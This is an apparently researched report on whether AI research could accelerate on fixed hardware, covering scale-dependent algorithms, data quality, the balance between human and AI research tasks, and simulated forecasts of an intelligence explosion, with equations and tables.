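In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Besiroglu said that software and hardware tend to improve at similar rates. The efficiency of traditional software has risen by roughly 30% a year, which is close to Moore's law. AI followed the same pattern until the rise of deep learning, when compute and software both began to improve faster. Besiroglu added that new algorithms often come from companies with many chips rather than from universities, and that several of the most important ones got more out of hardware. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel.

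Software progress has matched hardware growth only loosely. In the fields that Erdil and colleagues studied, linear programming software improved by only about 12% a year and the chess engine Stockfish by 55%. Their figure for SAT solvers isn't evidence for the pattern, because they derived it from hardware growth.

Even a close match wouldn't show that better hardware causes better software. Investment in AI pays for both chips and researchers, so it could drive both trends. Better software also makes each chip more useful, which gives companies a reason to buy more chips. Epoch AI suggests that better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient. If that is right, software progress would slow on fixed hardware, but it might not if the extra researchers were responsible for past progress.

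Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, objected that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil replied that this doesn't show compute is unimportant, because a company with a poor research culture can waste its chips. Measuring the importance of compute would require seeing how an entire industry progressed with 30 times less of it, and nobody has run that experiment.

### An advantage that grows with scale

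Researchers usually describe a software improvement with a single number, such as a twofold gain. But the gain from a scale-dependent innovation grows with training compute, so no single number describes it.

Software can then appear to improve even when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a new design is 10 times as efficient as an old one in this year's largest training runs, and 20 times as efficient in next year's larger runs. Anyone who measures progress against the old design will conclude that software efficiency doubled in a year.

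*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether this had happened with language models. Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. To find the inventions behind that gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

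Most components made little difference. A modern method of adjusting the parameters during training gave a 1.87-fold gain, and a better way of encoding word positions gave a 1.44-fold gain. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%. In total, these experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

The separate gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues put four old components back into a model at once. If the separate effects had multiplied, the model would have needed 3.43 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Multiplying the gains reported for individual inventions can therefore greatly exaggerate progress.

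They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older type of neural network that transformers replaced, in training runs from about 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP. In both designs, the prediction error L fell steadily as training compute C grew:

transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the error that would remain however good the model was, because text is never completely predictable. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its error falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal gives the transformer an efficiency advantage proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, which means the advantage grows about 2.4 times with each tenfold increase in training compute. In the experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. A transformer with components from 2017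 improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one, so the later changes added little to this effect.

The other large scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on bigger models. Two years later, the study behind DeepMind's model Chinchilla found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that this correction made little difference in the training runs of 2020 but reduces the compute needed for the largest runs they considered by almost a factor of ten.

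Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM when they extrapolate to 2×10^23 FLOP, which they take as the frontier in 2025. The switch to early transformers contributes 846-fold and the Chinchilla correction nearly tenfold, leaving about 2.5-fold for everything else. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two large changes account for 91% of the total. For 2012 to 2023, they find a 6,930-fold gain, about a third of what Ho and colleagues' estimate implies. Better data and many small inventions might explain the rest.

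Even if developers never changed a modern transformer's design, its measured advantage over the LSTM would rise by about 63% a year as training runs grew, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay the same.

### Can the curves be trusted that far?

The longest transformer runs used 10^18 FLOP and the longest LSTM runs less than 10^17. The total therefore depends on extending the curves by five or six orders of magnitude. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, calls this extrapolation heroic.

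Small errors in the exponents have large effects over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in a sensitivity analysis with a lower central estimate, a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. When they made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of it, so that finding is more secure than the size of the gain, which is very uncertain.

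That conclusion depends on training the LSTMs well. Developers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but hardly anyone has done this for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Earlier comparisons gave mixed results. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers for speech improved faster with scale than LSTMs, but Bansal and colleagues found little difference in 2022 between transformers and designs that mix the two. Ho and colleagues had warned that their extrapolation ignored scale-dependence.

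Gundlach and colleagues may also have underestimated the effect. They count "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text, as a constant twofold gain. James Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by Forethought in August 2026, cites one estimate of a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another of a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ in size, but in both the gain keeps growing with compute.

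### Do researchers need large runs to find these ideas?

An innovation that helps most at large scale may still be easy to spot at small scale, so automated researchers on fixed hardware might find it by running many small experiments.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argued that the most important ideas need a lot of compute. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago called an advance "compute-independent" if its benefits appear at small scale and persist or grow as scale increases, and "compute-dependent" if it brings little benefit, or even harm, until developers use a lot of compute. On a small version of GPT-2, three compute-independent improvements together gave a 3.5-fold gain. After reviewing earlier research, the team attributed gains of 10- to 50-fold or more to compute-dependent advances, and Josephson guesses that such advances account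 for about 99% of the total historical gain.

Josephson's finding adds little to the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues, because almost all the compute-dependent advances his team identified were the transformer and its derivatives. The team also classified advances mainly by reading earlier research and checking which models used them, without testing each one at several scales.

By Josephson's own definition, the transformer looks compute-independent. Gundlach and colleagues found that it was six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, which a single modern AI chip can perform within minutes. Even with its 2017 components, it was almost five times as efficient. On their fitted curves, the advantage disappears only when compute falls to around 10^13 FLOP. Automated researchers who tested a similar invention at several small sizes could therefore see that it worked and that its advantage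 grew with size.

Other ideas would be easier to miss. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, seemed to offer little in 2019 tests on small models, because memory wasn't yet a problem. Some techniques also require a capable model. In the reinforcement learning behind today's reasoning models, a model attempts problems and learns from its successes, so it must be able to solve some of them at the start. Tillman thinks this technique probably depends on scale, but he knows of no conclusive evidence. If it depends on the model's capability rather than the compute that went into it, better software could overcome this obstacle without more hardware.

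Josephson also considered DeepSeek, which had limited access to advanced chips. The final training run of its DeepSeek-V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek achieved this partly through innovations that work best at large scale. This shows that researchers can make a lot of progress without the largest training runs. But DeepSeek still used far more compute than earlier generations of models, and it could build on ideas that other companies had tested.

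Tillman and Davidson discussed the problem on Forethought's podcast in November 2026. The description of Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) lists the transformer and mixture of experts among breakthroughs that "only pay off at large scale", and raises the question of what this would mean for automated researchers with small experiment budgets. The transformer also beat its rivals in tiny runs, so "only" is too strong in its case. Tillman and Davidson also argued for publishing the evidence that could settle such questions, most of which is inside AI companies.

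### Did better data do more than better algorithms?

Scale-dependence can't easily explain every recent gain. Ho notes that AI capabilities improved in the year before he wrote, even though training compute didn't grow much. He thinks better data is a more likely explanation, although better data could also increase the benefit of scale.

Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the fullest case that most software progress came from better data. He writes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of AI-generated mathematics, code and questions similar to those in popular tests. Millidge also points to the money that AI companies spend on data. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around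 $1 billion. He admits he offers no detailed evidence, and proposes testing old and new designs on old and new data.

Patel and Han later ran a similar test, described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained combinations of recipes and collections with up to 10^19 FLOP, then tested the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

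If the two gains multiplied, the total would be about 44-fold. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and data directly with those of 2025, they found progress of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. As with the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the separate gains overstate the total.

The result may also exaggerate the importance of data for large models. Small models benefit from carefully selected text because they can store less, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Tillman cites a study which found that the benefit of filtering data shrinks as compute grows and eventually becomes negative. Patel and Han add that many improvements in model design were valuable because they made large training runs possible, a benefit that wouldn't show up in small runs.

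Nanochat, a small model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but costs about 600 times less to train. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to better use of the hardware and 8 to better data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they are consistent with Patel and Han's claim that data contributed more than algorithms to the progress of small models.

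Developers can also use a strong model to train a weaker one, a process called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT and took only 3% as much compute to train. This looks like more than 30-fold software progress only if the compute used to train BERT is left out. On fixed hardware, distillation could greatly reduce the compute needed to run each automated researcher. It would do less to make the best ones smarter, because the model being trained needs a better one to learn from.

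### How much progress would remain on fixed hardware?

Growth in training runs and the discovery of new methods both contribute to measured software progress. In growth rates:

measured progress = progress from new methods + ε · growth in training compute

Here ε measures how strongly the advantage of existing methods grows with scale. On fixed hardware, the second term is zero. The first term also includes better data, which can improve a model without new chips.

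Tillman used the results of Gundlach and colleagues to estimate the effect of growing compute. If training runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, software efficiency would have increased 155-fold from 2017 to 2025 instead of 21,400-fold, doubling about every 13 months rather than every 7. Almost all of that 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so progress at a fixed scale has been much slower since its invention.

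The table shows the value of r that each estimate would imply. All the values use the growth in research effort behind Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, about 1.8-fold a year. The values in the last three rows are new calculations.

| Estimate of software progress | Progress per year | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|
| Usual estimate, with growing training runs | 3-fold | 1.9 |
| Innovations studied by Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9-fold | 1.1 |
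| Public recipes and data, tested with up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.6-fold | 0.8 |
| Core learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla | 1.3-fold | 0.5 |

The last value comes from a guess in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that such algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018. That guess leaves out data, so it is too low for software as a whole. The estimates for small training runs also miss some progress, because AI companies keep their best methods secret and much of the recent improvement came from reinforcement learning after the main training run.

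If software is improving tenfold a year, as Ho believes, and half of that progress on a logarithmic scale depends on growing training runs, r would still be about 2. Scale-dependence therefore weakens the case for an explosion but doesn't rule one out. Ho says that studying the evidence has made him think an explosion is less likely, though still possible.

The limited supply of experiments is a separate obstacle. If compute has a weight of two thirds in research, r must exceed 3 after the gains from larger training runs are removed, and none of these estimates is that high.

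A company could still make its training runs somewhat larger without buying chips. OpenAI used less than a tenth of its R&D compute for final training runs in 2024, so it could make one run several times larger by giving up other work. If a tenfold larger run increased the advantage of existing methods as much as it did for the transformer, that advantage would grow by a factor of about 2.4. But the company could do this only once, and it would have much less compute left for experiments.

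Tillman gives a reason why scale-dependence might instead make an explosion more likely. Each increase in compute may open up a new set of useful ideas. Researchers have barely begun to explore the ideas that work best at today's largest scale, so automated researchers might find many of them quickly even if compute stopped growing. If compute first grew to 10^32 FLOP per training run, they might find methods that don't work at all at 10^27.

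This is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on earlier, smaller training runs. It suggests that there might be many new ideas to find, but it doesn't show that the search would keep accelerating. Once researchers had found the best ideas for that scale, fixed compute would prevent them from moving on to the next set. Ho also asks why, if improvements that work without growing compute are easy to find, researchers haven't already found more of them. Millions of automated researchers might succeed where people failed, but we can't tell from past progress whether they would.

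### Could a shortage of good data stop the acceleration?

If better data caused most of the progress, fixed hardware might limit further progress less. Ho suggests an explosion might be possible just by building better environments for reinforcement learning, the simulated tasks that models practise on. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that automated researchers could test many kinds of data improvement by training models on different data and comparing the results. But developers have largely improved data by selecting from text people had already written or paying experts to write more, and neither can continue indefinitely.

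In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson argues that data would slow an explosion but not stop it. He doesn't expect the amount of data to be a problem, because software progress means achieving the same results with less data as well as less compute, and because researchers can use the same data in many experiments.

The quality of training data is a harder problem. Companies can now pay experts to demonstrate their skills, or build training tasks from human-written software. Once AI is better than the best human experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. Davidson thinks this is possible because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. AI systems could also think for a long time about an answer and then train their successors to produce it quickly.

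He expects a second slowdown when AI invents new ways to build AI. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of articles, discussions and programs, not just from the paper that introduced it. A new invention would have no such material, so models that need many examples would be worse at using it at first. They could write the examples themselves, but this would take time and compute.

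Davidson argues that these difficulties would slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. In Jones's equation, this would lower the constant θ but leave r unchanged. For example, successive doublings that would have taken 30, 19 and 12 days would take 45, 28 and 18 if each took 50% longer. Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of an explosion.

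The argument can fail if good data gets harder to produce at every step. Suppose λ is 1 and each doubling of software efficiency makes the data work for the next one 20% harder, on top of the usual difficulty of finding ideas. Progress would still accelerate if r started at 1.9, because it would fall only to about 1.3, but an r of 1.1 would fall to about 0.85 and progress would slow down. Davidson's conclusion is therefore much safer if r starts well above 1.

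Past software progress may be a poor guide to how hard further progress would be. If much of it came from collecting knowledge that people already had, the measured r describes a period when good data was unusually easy to find. Davidson replies that data in many areas is already close to the level of the best human experts. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which he considers plausible, the effect must be small.

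Millidge is more pessimistic. AI companies have to pay experts for examples of so many skills, which he thinks shows that current systems still lack an essential ability to learn. Covering every skill this way would be slow and expensive, and he doubts that it would suddenly lead to superintelligence. Davidson expects automated researchers to solve this by inventing methods that learn from far fewer examples, as people do. But AI would already have to be good enough at research to invent such methods, and Davidson accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

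Many jobs outside AI companies may have no useful records for AI to learn from. This could delay the spread of AI through the economy, but it would matter less for AI research, where companies can watch their systems work and test the results. But each test takes compute, and so does the long thinking that would produce better examples. On fixed hardware, a shortage of data could therefore add to the shortage of compute.

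Davidson is much less confident about scale-dependent innovations. He writes that if progress would be half as fast without growing training runs, r would also halve, which could "very plausibly block" a software-only explosion.

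## What if humans must still do some of the research?

The usual argument for an explosion assumes that AI can do every research task. If people must still do some of them, a growing workforce of AI researchers may have to wait for a fixed number of humans. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, works out when progress would keep accelerating despite this limit.

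Humans currently still do some of the research at AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that in August 2026 the company's model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development but did none of the measured work entirely on its own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at the company worked 3.1 days for every day of human work.

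### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli imagines a company with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of inference compute. Capability is the share of the company's many different research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with each unit of inference compute. Higher efficiency has the same effect as hiring more AI researchers, while higher capability lets the existing ones do more kinds of work.

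Jones's equation doesn't make this distinction, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo the best AI researcher. In Tadepalli's model, if a task is beyond the abilities of the AI systems, adding more of them doesn't help.

Tadepalli uses "capability" and "efficiency" in unusual senses. If a model starts to write better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts this as a gain in efficiency because the model could already write code, though most people would say it has become more capable. Within each task, then, many mediocre systems can still replace one excellent system, which is easier to accept than the same claim about research as a whole.

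### Why does neither work alone?

The model treats research tasks as complements, so doing one task extremely well can't fully make up for neglecting another. The elasticity σ now describes how easily one task can replace another, rather than how easily labour can replace experiments. Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61.

Suppose that AI can do a share α of the tasks, that the company employs L people, and that its AI systems supply as much labour as X people. If the company divides the work as well as possible, its research effort is:

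R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This applies as long as each automated task gets more labour than each task done by humans. Otherwise, people return to some of the automated tasks, and research effort is L + X.

The table applies these formulas with σ at 0.61. It shows research effort as a multiple of what the human staff would achieve alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
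|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, greater efficiency soon stops helping. A hundredfold increase in AI labour, from 10 to 1,000 times human labour, raises research effort only from 4.3 to 5.8. Even unlimited AI labour could not raise it above 5.9, because people would still have to do the other half. In general, the human tasks impose a ceiling of:

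L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Economists call this a Baumol effect. When productivity rises quickly in some activities, the ones that lag behind determine overall growth. OpenAI expects this to happen in its own research, as the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of its researchers' time and become important bottlenecks. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that human attention already limits how much agents can usefully produce at the company. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

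Greater capability also stops helping if AI labour is scarce. With 10 times as much AI labour as human labour, research effort is about 11 whether AI can do 90% or 99% of the tasks. Learning new tasks doesn't give the company more chips, so the same amount of AI labour has to cover more work. Research effort can't exceed the total supply of labour, L + X.

### The smaller return decides

Tadepalli assumes that as the general level of AI technology, A, rises, AI labour grows in proportion to A^η and the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ). The total supply of labour then eventually grows like A^η, while the ceiling set by human tasks grows like A^(μ/(1−σ)).

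Research effort follows whichever of these grows more slowly. Putting each into Jones's equation gives two conditions for an explosion:

efficiency returns: r_E = λη/β > 1

capability returns: r_C = λμ / [(1 − σ)β] > 1

The efficiency returns, r_E, are the familiar r applied to the efficiency of running models. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the ceiling set by human tasks doubles when cumulative research doubles. An explosion requires both to be above 1. If r_E were 3 and r_C were 0.8, progress might accelerate at first but would eventually slow as researchers waited for the remaining human work.

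An explosion therefore doesn't require full automation. In this model, people always have some work left, but their share can keep shrinking fast enough for progress to accelerate.

### How fast is AI becoming cheaper to run?

Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, as in the simplest estimates of r, and here measures effort by staff numbers. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, which is a growth rate of 0.86 in natural logarithms.

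The efficiency figure combines four estimates. Half of the weight goes to a study by Gundlach and other colleagues, which used prices for openly available models to estimate how quickly the inference compute needed for a given score on graduate-level science questions had fallen. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they found that it fell by a factor of 3.2 a year.

The other three estimates measure training efficiency and share the remaining weight equally. Two are the estimates for language models and image recognition, which imply that efficiency rises about 2.7-fold and 2.5-fold a year. The third comes from the experiments on scale-dependent innovations and includes only gains that don't grow with scale. Those gains total 2.6-fold over 11 years, or about 9% a year.

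The weighted average is 0.92 in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The result depends heavily on the choice of weights. Using the price study alone would give 1.36, and using the third training estimate alone would give 0.10. Dropping that third estimate and splitting its weight between the other two would give about 1.24. It covers training models rather than running them, but it can't be dismissed, because it excludes gains that fixed hardware would prevent.

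Companies can also use more training compute to reduce the compute a model needs to run, for example by training a small model for much longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that this can reduce inference compute about tenfold if training compute rises 10- to 100-fold. If some of the measured efficiency gains came from extra training compute, efficiency would improve more slowly once training compute stopped growing.

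### From time horizons to automated tasks

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody outside the companies has a complete list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has divided its model development into 378 task categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals.

Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. Length here means how long a skilled person would take, not how long the AI works. The horizon of the leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to METR (2026).

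To turn this into a share of research, Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The share then depends only on the horizon and on how researchers' working hours are spread across short and long tasks. Tadepalli assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k).

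The value of k comes from tasks that METR paid skilled people to complete. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work (1 − 2^(−1.31)). If people still had to do 40% of research, the next doubling would reduce their share to 16%, and the one after to about 6%.

Some of the growth in the horizon came from larger training runs. Using an estimate by Whitfill and two colleagues, Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. With software progress alone, the horizon would double about every nine months instead of every four. The capability returns are then:

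r_C = k · f · g_h / [(1 − σ) · g_R]

Here f is the share due to software (0.46), g_h is the growth rate of the horizon (1.93) and g_R is the growth rate of research staff (0.86). The result is 3.45, far above the threshold. Each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling that human tasks set on research effort about 11-fold, but effort itself rises that much only if there is enough AI labour.

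### What does 49% mean?

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. The table shows the results.

| | Central estimate | Median simulation | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

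The median capability return is well below the central estimate because most of the values allowed for k and σ are lower than the central ones. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations, which therefore end in an explosion. In 37%, only the efficiency return is too low for an explosion. In 7%, only the capability return is too low, and in the remaining 7%, both are.

Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. The more informative result is that efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. On this evidence, AI is learning new research tasks fast enough, but its efficiency may not be improving fast enough.

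The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency progress is slowest, but 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth produce one.

Tadepalli suggests that a government trying to prevent an explosion should therefore slow efficiency gains before capability gains. At the central estimate, reducing the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough. At the top of the 95% interval, it would take a reduction of about 60%, and at the bottom, no explosion would occur even without a reduction.

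### The missing experiments

The model includes only the compute that runs automated researchers. It leaves out experiment compute and uses training compute only to correct the growth of the time horizon. Tadepalli says the model can't show whether a shortage of either would prevent an explosion. The 49% is therefore not evidence against the sceptics' main objection.

A rough calculation shows how much the omission could matter. Suppose experiment compute has a weight of two thirds in research and σ between compute and labour is 1, as in the middle case discussed earlier. With OpenAI's growth rates for staff and compute, Tadepalli's central estimates would fall to about 0.27 for efficiency and 0.86 for capability, both below the threshold. If compute had a weight of 0.4 instead, capability would be above the threshold at about 1.7, but efficiency would still be below it at about 0.54.

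Tadepalli measures research effort by counting only human staff, on the grounds that AI contributed little to research during the period. If AI tools were already adding to researchers' output, total effort grew faster than staff numbers and both estimated returns are too high. The data also don't cover the same period, since the staff figures begin in late 2022 and the price study covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

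### Do short tasks predict long ones?

The estimate of k relies on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. METR's collection contains 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. Research projects can take months, and nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for tasks that long.

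Including all tasks longer than one hour reduces k from 1.31 to 0.52. The capability returns would then be about 1.4 if nothing else changed. They would also be about 1.4 if k stayed at 1.31 but σ were 0, meaning that tasks could not replace one another at all. With both changes, the returns would fall to about 0.5. Capability therefore passes the test under either pessimistic assumption alone, but not under both.

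Another simplification is the sharp line between tasks that AI can and can't do. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters less than it might seem, because Tadepalli needs only the horizon's growth rate, and METR finds similar trends whether it requires success 50% or 80% of the time.

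A more serious problem is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real research. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they require little knowledge of earlier work. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. At OpenAI, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. If such work is hard to automate for reasons other than its length, the human share of research could shrink much more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

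People might always have to do some tasks, perhaps because a company or government insists on human approval. The ceiling would then stop rising and the acceleration would end, though this might happen late. If people always had to do 10% of the research, unlimited AI labour could still raise research effort up to about 370-fold if σ were 0.61, or tenfold if σ were 0.

The model could also underestimate AI. A system that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task, and prices for answering science questions might not reflect the gain. Tadepalli therefore leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which is central to some other forecasts.

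The model also doesn't cover full automation, which some experts expect within a few years. If AI took over the last human tasks, the capability condition would no longer apply and only the efficiency returns would matter. Those returns exceed 1 in 56% of Tadepalli's simulations, while both conditions hold in 49%. With these inputs, removing people from research entirely would make accelerating progress only modestly more likely.

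## How fast and how far could progress go on fixed hardware?

If AI takes over all of the research, the amount of progress that follows depends on how much research speeds up initially, whether progress then accelerates, and how much room software has to improve. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden include all three factors in a simulation. They conclude that software alone would probably bring more than three years of AI progress within one year, but probably not more than ten years' worth. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

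The simulation starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, so cognitive labour rises 900-fold. After that, compute stays constant, nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal, and every doubling of software doubles cognitive labour.

### Where do the inputs come from?

The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves right after full automation. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers, asked directly how much systems capable of this automation would speed up overall AI progress, gave answers from 2 to 20 times that averaged 5. If software had been responsible for half of the progress, that average implies a speed-up of about 10 times for software. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, the result was 28 times.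 The survey on working with less compute implies a speed-up of 21 times.

A simple formula that gives labour and compute equal weight and sets λ at 0.6 implies that progress would be about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below most of these figures because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

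They also cite a speed-up of 417 for AI that matches the best human researchers, from the research behind AI 2027. That number comes from estimating individual sources of speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland's final figure for such a system was 25, which is within the simulation's range.

The return to software research, r, has a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It already includes a discount for fixed compute, so progress accelerates if it is above 1. Davidson and Houlden reach the median in six steps:

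| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Training runs stop growing | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find before full automation, around 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the starting value was measured directly. The doubling in the second step is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. The cut from 3 to 1.7 comes from the difference between Epoch's and OpenAI's estimates of progress in computer vision. Tillman's later estimate of progress when training runs don't grow implies almost the same reduction.

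The cut from 4 to 3 is harder to defend. The simulation gives compute half of the weight in research. If experiment compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, half of past progress would have come from compute, and r would fall from 4 to 2. The remaining steps would then reduce it to about 0.8, and progress would slow down from the start. Davidson and Houlden make a smaller cut partly because they think near-frontier experiments matter most, and growing compute had not increased the number of those. But Davidson had questioned the need for near-frontier experiments only four months earlier, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*

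### The first doublings

To set the simulation's starting pace, Davidson and Houlden begin with Epoch's estimates, which suggest that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten this to six months to include improvements made after the main training run. They then halve it to three months because they measure software by how much research labour it provides, and they think a doubling of training efficiency is worth about two doublings of the number of AI researchers.

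With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling after full automation takes three months divided by 8, or 11.4 days. Each later doubling time follows from the one before:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers working in parallel doubles. Its median is 0.3, which is λ (0.6) multiplied by the weight of labour (0.5). If r is 1.2, the exponent is −0.05, so the second doubling takes about 3% less time than the first. The first four doublings take 11.4, 11.0, 10.7 and 10.3 days.

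This acceleration is very mild and temporary. The simulation lowers r by the same amount with each doubling of software, until r reaches zero when software can improve no further. Starting from 1.2, r falls to 1 a sixth of the way to that limit. The median distance to the limit is 11 years of AI progress at the recent pace. The other assumptions imply that a year of overall progress equals eight doublings of software, so r reaches 1 after about 15 doublings, which take just under five months. By then the pace has risen only from 8 times the old pace to almost 11 times, and it declines from there.

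Even so, the first year would bring roughly 35 doublings, or between four and five years of overall progress, mostly from the initial jump. If r were higher, at 2.5, the pace would double with every five or six software doublings until progress neared the limit.

### What do 60% and 20% mean?

Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with values drawn at random from their ranges. Three years of progress fit into one year in about 60% of the runs, and ten years in about 20%.

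"Three years" refers to overall AI progress, and Davidson and Houlden assume that compute and software each contributed half of it. With compute fixed, making three years of AI progress in one year therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, so three years of progress is a thousandfold increase. About three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

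The table gives the results for the main simulation and two variants. The last row is a new calculation in which progress jumps to its new speed and stays there without reaching a limit.

| Version | 3 years in one year | 10 years in one year | 3 years in four months | 10 years in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulation | 57% | 18% | 41% | 12% |
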